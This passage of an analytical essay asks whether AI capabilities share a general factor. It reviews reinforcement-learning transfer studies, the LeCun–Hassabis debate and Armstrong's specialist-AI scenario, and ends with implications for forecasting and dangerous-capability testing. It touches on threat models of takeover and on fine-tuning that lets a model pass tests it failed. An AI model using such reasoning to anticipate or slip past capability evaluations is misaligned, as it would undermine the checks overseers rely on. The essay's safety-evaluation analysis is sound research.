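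*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reported less encouraging results for reinforcement learning. It compared 18 models with their versions from before this training. On average, the models gained 2.9 percentage points in the areas they had trained on and lost 3.2 points elsewhere. Training in mathematics and programming helped with both subjects but not with fields such as law, medicine and finance, where the average change was −0.3 points. Results varied widely between models. One programming model gained 30 points in its own area and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger model from the same series gained about 25 points in both.

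The choice of starting model may explain some of the disagreement. Huan and colleagues began with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had little practice at answering questions, so almost any training could raise its scores. Its score on a planning test, for example, rose from 11 percent to at least 65 percent under both methods. In their training experiment, Hu and colleagues began with a model that had already learned to reason step by step. Mathematics training raised its mathematics scores by 3 points and lowered its other scores by 2.

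In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small base model on 5,000 competition problems in mathematics. Its score on a programming test rose from 59 to 83 percent, but its score on graduate-level science stayed at 43. The mathematics training raised its score on a test of open-ended conversation from 4 to 30 percent, while training on chat requests raised it to 61. The chat training also improved mathematics almost as much as the mathematics training did. Scores on a standard mathematics test rose from 72 percent to 79 with chat training and 80 with mathematics training.

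Yin and colleagues checked that the mathematics gains came from fewer reasoning errors rather than neater answers. They also found that 1,000 examples produced most of the improvement in mathematics and programming. If so few examples are enough, and chat works nearly as well as mathematics, the training is probably bringing out abilities the model already had.

This fits the results in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, for which Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models in six areas. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained in another area. They improved at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, and reading tables mainly when trained on the same kind of task. The researchers think this is because base models have already seen a lot of mathematics, programming and science. One logic test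 was the zebra puzzle, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out, for example, who owns which pet. Three models trained on mathematics or science scored 1 percent or less on it, while a model of the same size whose training included logic puzzles scored 39 percent.

Other experiments also found that improvements carry over to some tasks and not others:

- In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), models practiced arranging data in one kind of tree and then tried a harder kind that needs one extra skill. The practice helped only a little.
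- *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the same mathematics training moved two base models in opposite directions on many other tasks.
- In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), agents trained in one environment usually did better in unfamiliar ones too, but sometimes did worse.
- *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training a model to use software tools. Its scores on two tests for agents rose by 8 and 10 points, while mathematics, science and programming held steady or improved slightly.
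- In *MARO* (2026), practice at social interaction improved mathematics.

These results are evidence against both the idea that one ability determines every score and the idea that developers have to train each skill separately. None of the experiments measured persuasion, so they don't show whether a model that gets better at science will also get better at persuasion. Language models are trained on a great deal of persuasive writing, so persuasion may behave more like programming than like zebra puzzles. The models tested were also much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, which may transfer skills differently.

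### Superintelligence as a point on a line

Yudkowsky's drawing puts superintelligence on the same line as the village idiot and Einstein, but further along. The positive manifold is not enough to justify such a line, because it doesn't show that machines' strengths follow the same pattern as people's or that the pattern continues beyond the human range.

Body size shows why extrapolating a general factor beyond the range of the data is risky. Among adults, height, weight, reach and strength are all positively correlated, so a statistician could extract a general size factor. But a person ten times as tall, with the same proportions, would weigh 1,000 times as much and have bones with only 100 times the cross-sectional area. Each square centimeter of bone would carry ten times the usual load. The size factor describes ordinary people well, but it can't be used to predict whether someone that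 large could stand.

In *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview by Arnold (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane argues that "intelligent" is a term of evaluation, like "moral" or "rational". Whether someone is thinking or acting intelligently depends on the context. Someone who is poor at logic may be very good at understanding other people. Crane sees no hidden property behind these judgments for scientists to discover, and no single scale with a philosopher at the top and a bacterium at the bottom. He concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence.

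Crane is right that calling IQ performance "intelligence" is a choice rather than a discovery, but his conclusion about superintelligence doesn't follow from this. "Athletic" is also an evaluative term, and there may be no true scale of athletic ability, but someone who beat every rival at every event would still be the better athlete. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. That definition requires comparisons in each domain, not a common scale. Crane accepts that people have cognitive capacities that researchers can study, so he has no obvious reason to deny that a machine could exceed humans in each of them.

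### LeCun, Hassabis and whether people are general

In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether even people have general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, called human generality an illusion. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree, but argued that brains are roughly Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess.

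Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) set out LeCun's side in more detail in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. In their view, people feel general because they can't see the problems they are unable to handle.

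The fraction is tiny. There are about 10³⁰⁸ rules for answering yes or no on the basis of ten yes-or-no facts. But if someone picks one of these rules at random, no learner can do better than guessing on cases it hasn't seen, because for each unseen case, half of the rules that fit the known cases give yes and half give no. This limit applies to every possible machine, so it doesn't show that people are unusually specialized.

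Hassabis's appeal to Turing machines is also flawed, because being able to run any program is different from being able to learn any skill. A laptop with unlimited memory could compute anything computable, but only after someone had written the program. The range of skills people have learned is better evidence for his view. Losing to computers at chess doesn't refute it, because that reflects how well people play, not how many things they can learn.

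LeCun and Hassabis disagree less about the facts than about what to compare people with. People can solve a very wide range of problems compared with other animals, but only a very small share of all possible problems. We can't predict from either comparison when AI will match people. LeCun called predictions of human-level AI within a year or two delusional. Hassabis was also cautious, although he believes in general intelligence, and in January he described the AI systems of the time as "nowhere near" the human level (Fortune, 2026).

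The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that LeCun has since argued that language models are not intelligent, because real intelligence means solving new problems without prior training. The mathematical proofs of 2026 count against this view.

### Why specialized AI could still be dangerous

A machine can exceed people at many things without a single factor behind its abilities. A company could improve ten unrelated abilities one at a time until its system was better than people at all ten. So it is a mistake to conclude, as some people do, that if intelligence is many separate abilities, highly capable AI must be impossible or at least harmless. Goldfeder and colleagues deny that human intelligence is general, and they still expect AI that can learn to outperform people at any task people can do.

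They think specialized systems will get there first, since a system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably be worse at each than a specialist. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a model trained on all six areas together did about as well in each area as models trained on that area alone, and sometimes better. However, all six areas involved reasoning about text, so they have much more in common than predicting protein structures and folding laundry do.

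Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, considered in 2014 what would follow if specialists did win. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, he imagines AI designs with three abilities (social, spatial and scientific), each scored from 0 to 100. A design's power is the product of its three scores, so a serious weakness in one ability is costly. He supposes that these three designs are equally hard to build:

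| Social | Spatial | Scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 2,500 |

The specialist is the most powerful, even though the formula favors balance. Armstrong also supposes that specialists are hard to combine, so merging the social specialist with a spatial one might give scores of only 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205. He suggests that the most dangerous AI might therefore have minimal general ability and an overwhelming advantage in one area.

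The numbers are invented, so the example shows only that this could happen. Wei Dai, a writer on AI risk, objected that people learned chemical engineering and programming before evolution produced any animal specialized for them, which suggests that building a general learner and letting it specialize works well. Armstrong answered that evolution might be a poor guide to AI. Wei Dai's point seems stronger to the extent that AI developers have recently done the same thing, training a broad language model first and specializing it afterward. Even if general systems outperform narrow ones, a narrow system can still do harm. One reader pointed out that an AI that could only design weapons or viruses would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

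A lack of correlation between abilities can even make one kind of danger more likely. Suppose there are five dangerous abilities, and a new model has a 10 percent chance of reaching a harmful level in each:

| | At least one harmful ability | All five |
|---|---|---|
| The abilities always arrive together | 10% | 10% |
| The abilities are independent | 41% | 0.001% |

If a model's abilities are independent, someone is more likely to be able to use it for a harm that requires only one of them, such as designing a virus. Harms that require all five abilities at once, as taking over a country might, become much less likely. So the claim that AI without a general factor would be safer is wrong about the first kind of harm and partly right about the second.

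LeCun has a different reason for doubting that AI will take over. He argues that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate. That argument is about what an AI system wants, so its strength doesn't depend on whether there is a general factor.

### Forecasts and tests for dangerous abilities

These views lead to different forecasts and different ways of testing:

| View | How to forecast | How to test for danger |
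|---|---|---|
| One ability lies behind every score | Extend the trend in a general index | A few good tests indicate the rest |
| Developers pay for each ability | Look at what they are paying for | Test every dangerous ability |
| Skills transfer to some areas but not others | Measure which skills improve together | Test every ability, and retest after new training |
| Specialists beat generalists | Forecast each field separately | Include narrow systems as well as general models |

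If developers have to pay to develop each ability separately, progress could still be broad. Epoch AI expects that capabilities would keep improving quite generally as long as growth and investment let companies work on all of them. Forecasters would then need to watch companies' budgets and training data, and a fall in investment would slow progress across all abilities. Any transfer between skills would make progress cheaper, because training one skill would also improve others.

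A general index can help decide which models to test most urgently, but it can't replace the tests. Suppose a dangerous ability correlates with the index at 0.8, both follow a bell curve, and the ability becomes harmful at two standard deviations above the average model. A model with an average index score has about a 1 in 2,300 chance of being over that threshold. The chance rises to 2.3 percent for a model one standard deviation above average on the index, and to 25 percent for a model two standard deviations above. Even with such a strong correlation, three-quarters of the models with that highest score would be below the threshold, and some with much lower scores would be above it.

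These odds apply only if nobody has trained the model specifically on the dangerous skill. In the experiments by Yin and colleagues, training on 5,000 examples took about three hours on a single machine with eight processors. A model that fails a test today could therefore pass it soon after someone gets a copy and trains it further. Testers can check for this by doing some of that training themselves before a release.

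*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found that training affects a model's abilities in other areas in markedly different ways depending on the area trained, so a developer can't assume that harmless training leaves dangerous abilities unchanged. Retesting those abilities after each major round of training would show whether they had changed.

Goldfeder and colleagues think that testing skills one by one would never end, because there is no limit to the number of possible skills. They would instead measure how quickly a system learns new ones. For safety, this could mean measuring how much training a model needs before it can do something dangerous. That would be useful, especially for models that anyone can download and retrain, but individual tests would still be needed, because a model that learns slowly may already have learned the dangerous skill.
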